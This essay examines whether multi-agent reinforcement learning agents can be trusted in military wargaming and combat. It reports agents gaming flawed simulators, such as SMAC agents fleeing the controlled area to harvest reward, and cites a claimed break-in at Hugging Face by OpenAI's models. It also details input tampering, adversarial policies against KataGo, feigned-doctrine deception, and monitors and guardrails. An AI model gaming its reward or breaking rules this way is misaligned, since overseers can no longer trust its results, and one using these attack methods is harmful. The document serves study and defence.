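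Ellis and colleagues' new version, SMACv2, randomizes the unit types and starting positions for each battle. It also replaces uniform sight and attack ranges with values closer to those in the full game. Blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles when the two sides had equal numbers, but very few when 20 units faced 23.

Passing this test shows that a policy can handle new scenarios drawn from the range it trained on. SMACv2 uses the same unit-type probabilities in training and testing, so it does not show how a policy would handle something outside that range. Blue's agents might have practised with every mixture of tanks and infantry and still have no useful response to drones.

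Later work also casts doubt on how much SMACv2 changed. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, since an agent that has to work out where hidden enemies are should need to remember what it saw. Memory reliably improved results in only 16 scenarios, but those included all 12 StarCraft-style ones. This doesn't contradict the success of the blind agents, because memory can also help an agent keep its place in a memorised sequence.

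Tessera and colleagues then measured whether one agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's actions. It did on two-thirds of the old-style maps and two-thirds of the new-style ones, so the redesign may not have made sharing hidden information any more important. But they tested only three new-style maps, and their measurements describe what two common algorithms learned, which may not be everything the maps require. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise concludes that many common benchmarks don't require agents to reason over time or base their behaviour on what they observe. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can fight with incomplete information.

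The number of units matters too. *StarCraft+* introduces StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA), a benchmark in which learning algorithms control both sides. With equal forces, COMA was the weakest of the eight algorithms. When COMA had six marines against five, all the algorithms, including the strongest, lost to it almost every time.

*StarCraft+* treats this as a sign that current algorithms are too sensitive to troop numbers, but the loss may have been hard to avoid. In Lanchester's square law, a classic model of aimed fire between identical units, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. Six marines against five therefore have relative strengths of 36 and 25, and the larger side should win with about $\sqrt{36-25}\approx 3.3$ marines left. The agents had also trained at this disadvantage, so the result does not show how they would react to an unexpected extra enemy. Basak and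 colleagues' experiment, in which a different starting position led to different tactics, is a better reason to expect problems when the set-up changes.

### A simulator that misrepresents combat

Training favors the tactics that score best in the simulator, and some score well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose Blue compares 100 tactics that would each win half of all real battles, and the simulator's estimate for each one contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best-looking tactic will appear to win about 75% of battles, but it will still win only 50% of real ones. With 10,000 tactics, the best-looking one will appear to win almost 90%, and its real win rate will still be 50%. A longer search in the same flawed simulator can therefore make the results look better without improving the tactics.

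*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of agents that exploited errors like this. One comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on SMAC. In early experiments, the agents' rewards rose steadily, and the researchers believed that the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. *StarCraft II*'s own AI then took over the units and commanded them fairly competently. The researchers had to change how the boundary worked.

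Agents can still find other loopholes after designers close one. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders first won by holding a wall in front of them and running away forever. After the designers enclosed the playing area, the seekers learned to get over the hiders' walls by riding on top of boxes, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to shove ramps through the outer wall at the right angle so that the seekers couldn't use them.

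A small error in a weapon's accuracy would be much harder to spot in a replay than a flying box or the armoured vehicles that the Army researchers noticed crossing impassable terrain in TigerClaw. If the simulator makes tanks slightly too accurate while moving, Blue's agents will learn to attack on the move more often than they should, which would look to an officer like an ordinary, aggressive tactic.

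A simulated enemy can be wrong in the same way. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom* and then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, and sometimes made fireballs disappear as they formed. This didn't work in the real game, because the agent had reached situations unlike those the network had learned from, where the network's predictions were wrong.

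The Army researchers' proposal runs the same risk if Blue trains against a Red force simulated by a neural network trained on recordings. Blue's agents might find an odd formation, absent from the recordings, that makes the simulated anti-tank team hold its fire when the real team would shoot.

Some learned skills carry over from the simulator to the real world, and learned agents have flown real aircraft in tests. But flying is an easier case than ground combat, because engineers can measure how an aircraft responds to its controls, while nobody can measure before a war how long a frightened platoon will hold a ridge under artillery fire.

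### Can a model represent a human commander?

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), Margo Cohen doubts that language models will ever play a matrix game, in which players argue about what should happen next, the way a professional wargamer would. People forget things, and they may resent the person running the game or favor some players over others. They also play with survival in mind, whether of a few soldiers or a whole government, while a model tries to produce the best output for a set goal. Cohen also doubts that an AI player would respect the rules, citing the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company, by OpenAI's models.

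Cohen writes about language models, but the point about survival applies at least as strongly to a MARL agent, which protects its units only as far as doing so raises its reward. Chance and colleagues had a similar worry, that their Red aircraft took risks a real commander might refuse. A designer can add a penalty for losses, but setting it correctly requires knowing how much the enemy commander fears losses.

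Training on records of real commanders would help, but pooling the records can hide differences between commanders. Suppose the records cover ten Red commanders, of whom five always put the anti-tank team on the ridge and five always put it in the village. A model trained on the pooled records will choose each place half the time, which matches the average but none of the ten commanders. Blue would not learn from it that a single battle reveals where a given commander will put the team next time. Many of the available records would also come from exercises, where commanders may act differently because lives are not at stake.

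The developers' best argument is that an agent without the planners' decades of shared army experience might find options they would miss. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*, quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that nobody can list the things that would not occur to them. Black and Darken also accept that wargames neither predict wars nor fully reproduce them, that success in games with fixed rules is hard to transfer to military operations, and that winning a game is only the first step towards giving a commander useful advice.

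How much Cohen's objection matters depends on what Blue wants to know. To find out what Red *could* do, Blue needs an agent that uses Red's actual equipment and obeys the laws of physics, and it doesn't matter much whether the agent thinks like a Red officer. To exploit Red's habits, Blue needs to know what Red *will* do. Schelling's point doesn't help with that, because an attack that would never occur to Blue's planners might never occur to Red's either. RAID's 30-minute forecasts of human players are better evidence that software can predict people, but RAID had complete information about everyone's location.

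### Training on more variety

One remedy is to train against more opponents. Kim and colleagues combined 63 opponent strategies with different starting distances to make 189 versions of each battle. In the largest test, agents trained on 30 versions and fought in 10 new ones. The table shows the average share of battles they won, over five maps and eight training runs per map.

| Training method | 30 familiar versions | 10 new versions |
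|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 53.5% | 17.2% |
| MAPPO with a network that infers the current situation | 53.6% | 18.2% |
| Training against worst-case disturbances | 46.5% | 9.5% |
| LEICA, Kim and colleagues' method | 63.5% | 33.9% |
| LEICA with expert knowledge of the battle | 69.7% | 45.9% |

MAPPO did not learn a general way of fighting from thirty versions. Adding a network that infers the situation, much as an opponent model does, raised its win rate in new versions by only one point, although it helped more in smaller tests. LEICA gives agents an extra reward for changing things they directly control, such as their own positions, when those changes are likely to affect what the enemy does next. In the river example, it might reward a tank for moving to where the anti-tank team will turn to face it.

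LEICA did best in every test, but it still lost about two-thirds of the battles in this set of new versions. Its average win rate across all the tests, 59.5%, is higher because it includes smaller tests with only 3 or 10 training versions. Those tests also used different new versions, so comparing the results can't show whether more variety in training helps. The versions differed in starting distance as well as strategy, so distance may explain some of the failures.

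The results from SC2BA are more favourable, but the tests are less demanding. In one mode, an algorithm trains against nine fixed opponents in random order. *StarCraft+* reports that this usually improved results against the game's built-in AI, but the agents had already trained against that AI as one of the nine. In another test, agents trained against a learning opponent fought agents trained only against the built-in AI, and did better. This suggests some benefit against new opponents, though the weaker agents had trained only against a script.

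Better opponents produce richer tactics. When Hill trained four defenders against an attacker that was also learning, they spread out to cover separate threats in 93% of battles and concentrated their fire in 81%, compared with 13% and 9% for defenders trained against a random attacker. Hill did not test either group against an attacker it had never met, so it is unknown whether the richer tactics would work against a new opponent.

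Randomising the scenario follows the same logic. If $\xi$ stands for everything the designer varies, such as the terrain, the number of units and the accuracy of weapons, Blue maximises its average result over all of it:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[U_B(\pi_\theta,\pi_R;\xi)\big].$$

Suppose Blue doesn't know whether Red's missiles hit 40% or 80% of the time. Drawing a different hit rate for each battle favours tactics that work reasonably well across the whole range, and Blue gains less from exploiting one wrong figure. SMACv2 shows that randomisation stops agents from memorising a single battle. But randomisation can't prepare agents for anything the designer left out of $\xi$, and a good average result can hide a disastrous one in a rare case.

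The design of the neural network can also help. An ordinary neural network has a fixed input for each unit or computer, so it can't accept an extra one, and even reordering the inputs may cause errors. King and colleagues instead represented a computer network as a graph, with computers as points and their connections as lines, and applied the same calculation to every point. In a separate simulator, they trained an agent on one random network of 40 computers and tested it on 50 new networks. It scored 0.996, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 and 0.20 for two earlier methods.

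In combat, the points could be units, and the lines could show which units can see or shoot each other. One policy could then command ten tanks and still work when seven remain. Only three of the fourteen methods reviewed by Asher and colleagues could handle such a change in numbers. Black and Darken propose a related idea for wargames, in which observations keep the same form whatever the size of the scenario.

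King and colleagues also found that an agent can be robust to one change but not another. The agent that had coped with the slower attackers used a graph but still relied on a fixed order of computers. When the researchers shuffled the order, its score fell to −1,951, about as bad as choosing actions at random. The scores of two versions with more flexible designs changed by less than 2%. The trade-off was a weaker result in the original contest, where the better of the two had a total penalty of 60.1, compared with 54.6 for Cardiff. Both also struggled when eight extra computers nearly doubled the number of targets.

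King and colleagues' entry was the best learned entry in the later CAGE Challenge 4, where five agents defended networks of random size. It finished fifth overall, behind four entries that used hand-written rules.

### An enemy that changes during the war

All these remedies prepare Blue before the fighting starts, but Red can keep changing afterwards. There is little evidence about opponents that do this. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues use opponents that react to Blue's moves but never learn from them, and they leave learning opponents outside their scope.

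SC2BA comes closer to real conditions because, in its paired mode, both sides keep learning for 10 million steps. Their win rates rise and fall as each adapts to the other, whereas many algorithms settle at win rates close to 100% against the built-in AI. *StarCraft+* concludes that no fixed strategy can guarantee steady victory against an opponent that keeps learning. But the paired algorithms could fight as many battles as they needed, while a real army has to adapt after a few.

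Blue could retrain during the campaign. How well that works depends on the total delay, $d$, between a change in Red's doctrine and the arrival of a new counter, compared with the time between changes, $\tau$. If Blue wins a share $w_{\text{new}}$ of battles with an up-to-date counter and $w_{\text{old}}$ with an outdated one, its average for $d\le\tau$ is

$$W=w_{\text{old}}+(w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}})\left(1-\frac{d}{\tau}\right).$$

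Suppose Red changes its doctrine every 30 days. Blue needs 10 days to see enough fighting to model the new doctrine, a day and a half to train a counter (about what Red Force Response took for its coastal battle) and five days to test it. Blue can then use the counter for only 13.5 of the 30 days. If an up-to-date counter wins 90% of battles and an outdated one wins 30%, Blue wins 57% overall. A general-purpose policy that won 75% whatever Red's doctrine would be better, and Blue would have to cut its total delay from 16.5 days to 7.5 to match it.

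Retraining also has to preserve what the agents have already learned, because Red may well go back to an old doctrine once Blue has stopped preparing for it. Including old opponents in the training, as AlphaStar's training did, helps but takes more computing time.

Even if Blue skipped the five days of testing, the delay would still be 11.5 days, and Blue would win 67% of its battles. Blue would spend most of those 11.5 days waiting for Red to fight often enough to reveal its new doctrine, and a faster computer can't shorten that wait.

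## Can an enemy deliberately mislead the system?

An enemy can deliberately mislead the system, at least in simulation. Small changes to a learned commander's inputs have made it send its troops to empty parts of the map, and a Go program that loses to amateurs has beaten the strongest public one. Red could try to mislead Blue's software in three ways.

| Method | What Red does | Example at the river |
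|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Alters the data before they reach Blue's software | Red breaks into a sensor link and changes the map that Blue's agent receives |
| Adversarial policy | Behaves in a way that triggers a mistake in Blue's policy | A Red vehicle drives in odd circles, and Blue's tanks stop in the ford |
| Feigned doctrine | Fights in a false pattern, so that Blue learns the wrong opponent model | The anti-tank team leaves the ridge early in several skirmishes, then stays for the main battle |

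Only tampering makes Blue's data false. An adversarial policy or a feigned doctrine can work even if every sensor reports correctly.

### Altering what a commander sees

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) tested tampering on a learned commander of the kind the Army had built for TigerClaw. Its neural network received a 256-by-256-pixel map image and 287 numbers describing the units and the state of the game. For each group of units, such as tanks or aviation, it chose to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map.

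The researchers used two *StarCraft II* scenarios. Blue attacked in one, TigerClaw, and defended Fort Irwin, California, in the other. Red followed a fixed script in both. The researchers trained agents on clean data with two standard algorithms, PPO and A3C. They then simulated an attacker who intercepted each observation and shifted it slightly in the direction most likely to change the agent's preferred order. They capped the size of each change so that it was hard to see. The agents fought 100 battles under each condition.

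In most cases the median reward fell steeply, even with very small changes. Larger changes lowered it further, but by less and less. Results with small changes varied a lot from battle to battle, so an attacker could not have counted on them in any single battle.

When the attacker altered the PPO agent's inputs in TigerClaw, Blue's aviation, which it needed to win, finished with 2% of its health, while Red's finished with 77%. The agent sent troops to areas with no Red units, and some units moved back and forth around one spot. At Fort Irwin, Blue retreated, although it normally pursued Red. It lost only slightly more units than usual because it avoided much of the fighting, but Red survived in far better condition.

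The experiment assumes that the attacker knows the network, including its internal weights, and can change Blue's data during the battle. Red would have to steal a copy of the software and break into Blue's sensor feeds. The results don't show what an enemy could do with only one of these. But Dabholkar and colleagues chose a fast method of calculating the changes over more powerful ones, so a well-equipped attacker might do more damage. They also didn't test random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the harm required a deliberate attacker.

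### Why partly trained agents resisted better

The A3C agent in TigerClaw hardly reacted to the tampering, but it also scored much lower than the PPO agent on clean data. To test whether the algorithm caused this resistance, the researchers trained another PPO agent for only 1 million steps, instead of about 40 million, so that it scored about as well as the A3C agent. The new PPO agent resisted the attack about as well as the A3C agent did.

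They then took one observation and altered it at random 10,000 times, within the same cap. The two weaker agents nearly always gave the same orders, while the fully trained agent's orders changed more. The weaker agents were hard to mislead because small differences in their inputs barely affected them.

That resistance doesn't make the weaker agents better commanders. An officer who always orders an attack on the centre, regardless of reports, can't be misled by false ones but can't use true ones either. The fully trained agent presumably scored higher because it had learned to react to details, which an attacker can falsify. Dabholkar and colleagues treat the link between training and resistance as a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from two weak agents in one scenario. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any measure of robustness that omits the agent's performance on clean data.

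### Opponents that win by confusing

Red can mislead Blue without access to Blue's data if Red's behaviour can produce observations that Blue's policy handles badly. A policy trained to do this to a particular opponent is called an adversarial policy. Red would train one much as Blue trains a counter to Red.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies* with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker, which could play against the runner but had no access to its network. The new blocker won 86% of the time, after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

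The researchers then hid the blocker's movements from the runner. The runner now beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose from 47% to 78%. The attacker had exploited the same information that helped the runner in normal games. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

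These robots were not especially skilful, so a much stronger agent might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour.

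The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker, because it was not good at Go in general.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. An enemy could likewise use a computer to find a weakness in Blue's policy and then teach its officers to exploit it.

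Other Go programs also had this weakness. The trained attacker won 6.1% of games against a second superhuman program and 3.5% against a third without practising against either, and people have used the ring trick to beat several others. An enemy that can't obtain Blue's software might therefore practise against similar software.

### Attempts to defend the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was setting up the ring trick. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

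In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was this same defence, after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained fresh attackers against each defended program.

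| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prepared positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on prepared positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker from the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

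The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The other attackers all used variations of the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but what the programs learned about one often did not carry over to another.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had already played. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won 4% at 4,096. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

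Tseng and colleagues found that defending against known attacks took much less computing power than finding new ones. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers used 18 times as much as training the defenders. They suggest that population methods such as PSRO might find and remove these weaknesses automatically, but they did not test this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that uses less computing power. It looks for situations where a multi-agent policy fails, without training an attacker. Faster searching would let a defender fix more weaknesses, though it couldn't establish that none remained.

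Go is a favourable case for the defender because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and each turn allows only a limited set of moves. A Red brigade has far more ways to act unexpectedly.

### Attacks on teams of agents

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended adversarial policies to teams with limited information. The attacker controlled one to four "prey", which were chased by two or three trained "predators". The prey often couldn't see all the predators, so the researchers trained a separate prey policy for each number of visible predators and switched between them during the game. Under the three kinds of limited visibility tested, the predators' performance fell to between 52% and 59% of its normal level. Training the prey took about 2.4% as long as training the predators.

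The comparison overstates the damage, because "normal" meant chasing simple prey that moved in straight lines until they hit something. Swapping the predators gives better evidence. In one setting, the learned predators caught the simple prey in 90% of games and the adversarial prey in 58%. Predators that followed a simple rule caught the simple prey in 26% of games and the adversarial prey in 31%. The adversarial prey were therefore not harder to catch in general, although the rule-following predators were poor hunters.

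Five rounds of retraining did not stop the attack. Ma and colleagues got better results by giving the predators several policies and switching among them, but only if the attacker had not practised against them all. When the attacker had practised against every policy, the attack lost less than 0.3% of its effect. When it had practised against only a third of them, the attack usually became weaker, in one case by 43%, but in a few cases it became stronger. Blue might therefore benefit from giving its brigades different policies and keeping some in reserve, as long as Red didn't steal them all.

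The attacker does not have to be one of the combatants. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports effective attacks that work through neutral agents, including in a driving simulator.

### Planting a false pattern

If Red knows that Blue is modelling it, Red can use its early actions to mislead Blue. Suppose Red's anti-tank team leaves the ridge early in each of three skirmishes, although it could destroy one more vehicle each time by staying. Blue concludes that Red's doctrine is to strike once and withdraw. In the main battle, Blue therefore sends its tanks into the ford soon after the first missile. The team is still on the ridge, and destroys ten more vehicles than it otherwise would have.

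Let $C$ be the cost of each early action, $n$ the number of such actions, $G$ the gain from the surprise, and $p$ the probability that Blue falls for it. The feint pays on average if

$$pG>nC.$$

Here $n=3$, $C=1$ and $G=10$, so Red needs better than a 30% chance of success.

The argument assumes that Blue learns from Red's recent behaviour, that Red can guess roughly how, and that the later battle matters more than the skirmishes. An army can often meet the third condition by choosing when to reveal its real tactics. It is harder to get several units to pass up good opportunities for weeks without anyone leaking the reason. Blue may also not notice the skirmishes, and then Red will have passed up those opportunities for nothing.

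Red can even create a false pattern without losing anything, as in the two-pass game while Blue still splits its guard evenly. If Blue starts out thinking Red is equally likely to choose passes by coin toss or to go north 70% of the time, three northern attacks in a row raise Blue's confidence in the northern habit to 73%. That is just enough for Blue to guard the north every time, and Red can then attack in the south.

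### Do experiments support the feint?

An enemy can mislead a learning system in small games. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a victim that always picks the action that would have done best against the deceiver's past actions. It compares the deceiver's best possible sequence of actions with the best fixed mixture of actions it could have announced in advance. Across 500 randomly generated games per setting, deception brought a substantial gain in zero-sum games and a consistently small one in games where the players' interests could overlap. The total gain grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

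In some games the deceiver could gain nothing, because one action was best for the victim whatever the deceiver did. If the ford is Blue's best route wherever the anti-tank team waits, Red has no reason to plant a false pattern. The victim in these experiments was also unusually easy to fool, because it never randomised and the deceiver knew its rule exactly.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) showed how to deceive a victim that uses Bayes' rule. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offered to share some money, and both players got nothing if the receiver refused. The receiver's list of possible senders included two selfish types and one that made offers at random. Refusing could push a selfish sender to offer more but had no effect on a random one. The deceptive sender opened with a generous offer,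 which a selfish type would hardly ever make, so the receiver decided that the sender was random and stopped refusing. The sender then cut its offers sharply and kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

This result shows a danger in adding a catch-all doctrine to Blue's list of Red's possible doctrines. The random type fitted every offer equally well, just as the catch-all fits every Red action equally well. If Blue becomes passive whenever the catch-all looks likely, Red can make Blue passive by acting in ways that make the catch-all look likely.

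A feint can also backfire. Red gains from misleading Blue only if the false belief changes what Blue does. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023), a pursuer tried to intercept an agent on its way to a goal. It caught an honest agent in 64.5% of trials and a deceptive one in 54.0%. But in some trials the pursuer believed the agent was heading for the false goal and barely changed course, so it caught the deceptive agent where the honest one would have escaped.

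Red may prefer to hide its aims instead of suggesting false ones. *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018) left deceiving inverse reinforcement learning to future work. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a method for a radar, which chooses slightly worse responses so that an enemy can't reconstruct its strategy. The radar does this because an enemy that knows what it is trying to achieve can predict its behaviour and jam it, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

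Red's own agents could learn some of this. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that plays a board game with hidden pieces. DeepNash chased an opponent with a weak piece as if that piece were its strongest, and the opponent lost its spy trying to capture it. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), researchers gave agents in a team game an extra reward for deceptive actions and found that deception worked as a strategy.

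None of these experiments planted a false doctrine in a combat simulation. They show that the mechanism works when the deceiver understands how its victim learns, but they do not indicate how large $p$ or $C$ would be for a real army.

### How well could Blue protect itself?

Adversarial training means adding attacks to the training games, as KataGo's developers did. It works against attacks that Blue has already found. When Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner, the adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a new blocker then tripped the runner up and did at least as well as the old one had. Retraining also weakened the runner against the ordinary blocker, which it could no longer beat after retraining only against the adversarial one. A runner retrained against both lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%.

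A less demanding defense against a feigned doctrine is for Blue to cap how much it risks by relying on its opponent model. Such a cap protected Li and Huang's poker agent when an opponent baited it.

Input checks flag data that seem wrong. Blue could compare two independent sensors, so that an attacker would have to break into both. It could also monitor the activity inside its own neural network. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, this activity was clearly abnormal when a robot faced an adversarial opponent. But in one of their games, ordinary opponents that the monitor had not seen before produced activity as abnormal as a randomly moving opponent did, so they would have set off false alarms. False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If 1% of observations are false and a check catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, only 16% of its alarms are genuine.

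Checking individual observations won't expose a feint, because Red really did leave the ridge. Alon and colleagues instead had the victim compare its opponent's behaviour and its own rewards with what its model predicted. When they didn't match, the victim stopped trusting the model and switched to a defensive policy. This reduced the deceiver's advantage in both games they tested, although a cleverer opponent could learn to stay just below the alarm threshold. If Red keeps up its false pattern perfectly, there may be no mismatch until Red breaks it, when Blue has already sent its tanks into the ford.

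Human review has a better chance against tampering and adversarial policies. The alterations to Blue's map were meant to be too small for a person to notice, so an officer looking at the same map would still see roughly where Red was and could question an order to attack an empty area. A decent amateur Go player can see the danger in the ring of stones. But the officer must look at the battle itself, because the software's confidence may give no warning, as KataGo's didn't. A feigned doctrine is harder for people to catch, since an officer who had studied the same three skirmishes would probably also expect the team to leave the ridge.

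## What testing would justify trust in combat?

A series of different tests could justify trust within stated limits. Simulated victories alone would not be enough, however many there were, because trials measure performance only under conditions the testers chose, and in a war the enemy chooses many of the conditions. How much testing a system needs depends on how much harm its mistakes would do.

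### What 300 successes prove

Suppose Blue's agents fight 300 independent test battles without a serious failure, such as firing on a friendly unit. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance drops to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx 1\%.$$

After 300 test battles without a serious failure, Blue can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free battles, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Even 1% may be too high. If fifty brigades each used the agents once a day, a 1% failure rate would mean one serious failure among them every two days on average.

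Three hundred battles against one scripted Red also test the agents against only one doctrine. To be 95% confident that the agents would fail against fewer than 5% of Red's possible doctrines, Blue would have to test them against 59 doctrines drawn at random and see no failures. Nobody has a complete list to draw from. Kim and colleagues used 10 new versions of each battle in their largest test. At the same confidence level, an agent that succeeded in all 10 might still fail in up to 26% of similar versions.

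Random sampling also gives little protection against an enemy who looks for weaknesses. If the agents always fail in a situation that arises in 1 of every 500 test battles, there is a 55% chance that 300 battles will never include it. An enemy who discovers the situation can create it on purpose, raising the failure rate from 0.2% to nearly 100%. KataGo's strong results in ordinary games likewise did not reveal the weakness that let an attacker beat it 97% of the time.

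### A sequence of tests

The cheapest tests should come first, since a system that fails them doesn't need the expensive ones.

A test team can start with opponents that it has kept hidden from the developers. If the agents still do well, they have learned more than how to beat the opponents they trained against. Most of the military experiments so far have not checked this. But once the developers see which hidden opponents beat their agents and retrain, those opponents become training data and no longer serve as an independent test. The hidden opponents also come from people on Blue's side, who may all misunderstand Red in the same way.

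Next, the team can freeze Blue's policy and train a Red attacker against it. If the attacker wins, Blue has a weakness, at least in that simulator. If it loses, the result means little unless the attacker had plenty of computing power and good access to Blue's software, so the test report should state how much of each it had. An attacker that broke a defended Go program needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train that program. An attacker trained with only 1% of the computing power used to train Blue would therefore be a weak test.

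Human experts come third. Officers who have studied Red's army can judge which attacks Red could really carry out, and they may think of tricks that a trained attacker would be unlikely to find by trial and error. They should play the same frozen policy many times, because people exploit a program better once they have learned how it plays. But this testing is slow, since an officer playing three games a day completes only 60 in four working weeks.

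The team should then run the same policy, without retraining, in a simulator built by different people. A sharp drop in performance would suggest that the tactics relied on a peculiarity of the first simulator. Similar performance would be less informative, since both simulators may be built on the same wrong assumption about how long frightened troops hold a position.

Field trials can expose errors that every simulator shares, because the mud, radios and sensors are real. But trials are expensive, so there will be few of them, and safety rules forbid much of what happens in battle. Blue's own soldiers will also play Red, following Blue's idea of Red's doctrine.

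Direct evidence about the actual enemy comes only from monitoring the system after it is fielded. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to monitor AI agents that use tools and keep a memory. Operators save a frozen copy of the system that passed its tests, regularly feed it a sample of live inputs, and check whether the fielded version now behaves differently.

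A MARL policy needs a similar check after every update, because retraining produces a new policy and earlier clean trials no longer count. The team also needs a new check whenever its make-up changes. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each gave unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. Combat units differ from language models, but parts of Black's hierarchy that were tuned one at a time also worked badly together, which suggests that the same caution applies.

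Monitoring can't replace the earlier tests, because it finds a failure only after it happens. An enemy who knows of a weakness may also wait for an important battle to exploit it, in which case months of normal behaviour would prove very little.

### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) took learned agents through part of this sequence. It began in simulation with the AlphaDogfight Trials, where agents from eight companies fought one-on-one in knockout tournaments. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by a competing team, explains that DARPA started with close-range dogfights because pilots must master basic manoeuvres before they learn missions such as suppressing air defences. The team's agent switched among several learned policies, each specialised for one part of a fight.

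In August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. From those results, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent would beat that pilot more than 55% of the time. The wins don't show how it would do against a pilot who had spent a month looking for its weaknesses.

The programme then moved to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI agent can fly. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), developers loaded an agent onto the aircraft and flew several sorties against simulated adversaries. This was a sensible intermediate step because the agent faced real aerodynamics without the risk of hitting an opposing aircraft. In September 2023 the agent flew against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off but did not need to during the dogfights.

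Later flights tested a way to enforce limits on whatever is flying the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter that checks each command before the aircraft carries it out. It uses a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which measures how far the aircraft in state $x$ is from breaking a limit. In a simple version, the filter allows a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

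where $\dot h$ is how quickly the margin is changing and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that satisfies the condition. Take a minimum altitude, with $\alpha=0.1$ per second. An aircraft 1,000 metres above the minimum could descend at up to 100 metres per second, but at 100 metres above it could descend at only 10.

In flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, the filter passed all 14 test points, including ones where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. After 14 passes in random trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. The evidence here is stronger than that because the testers chose demanding cases and a mathematical argument also supports the filter. A human flew the aircraft in these tests, so they provide little evidence about how an AI pilot behaves when the filter keeps overriding it.

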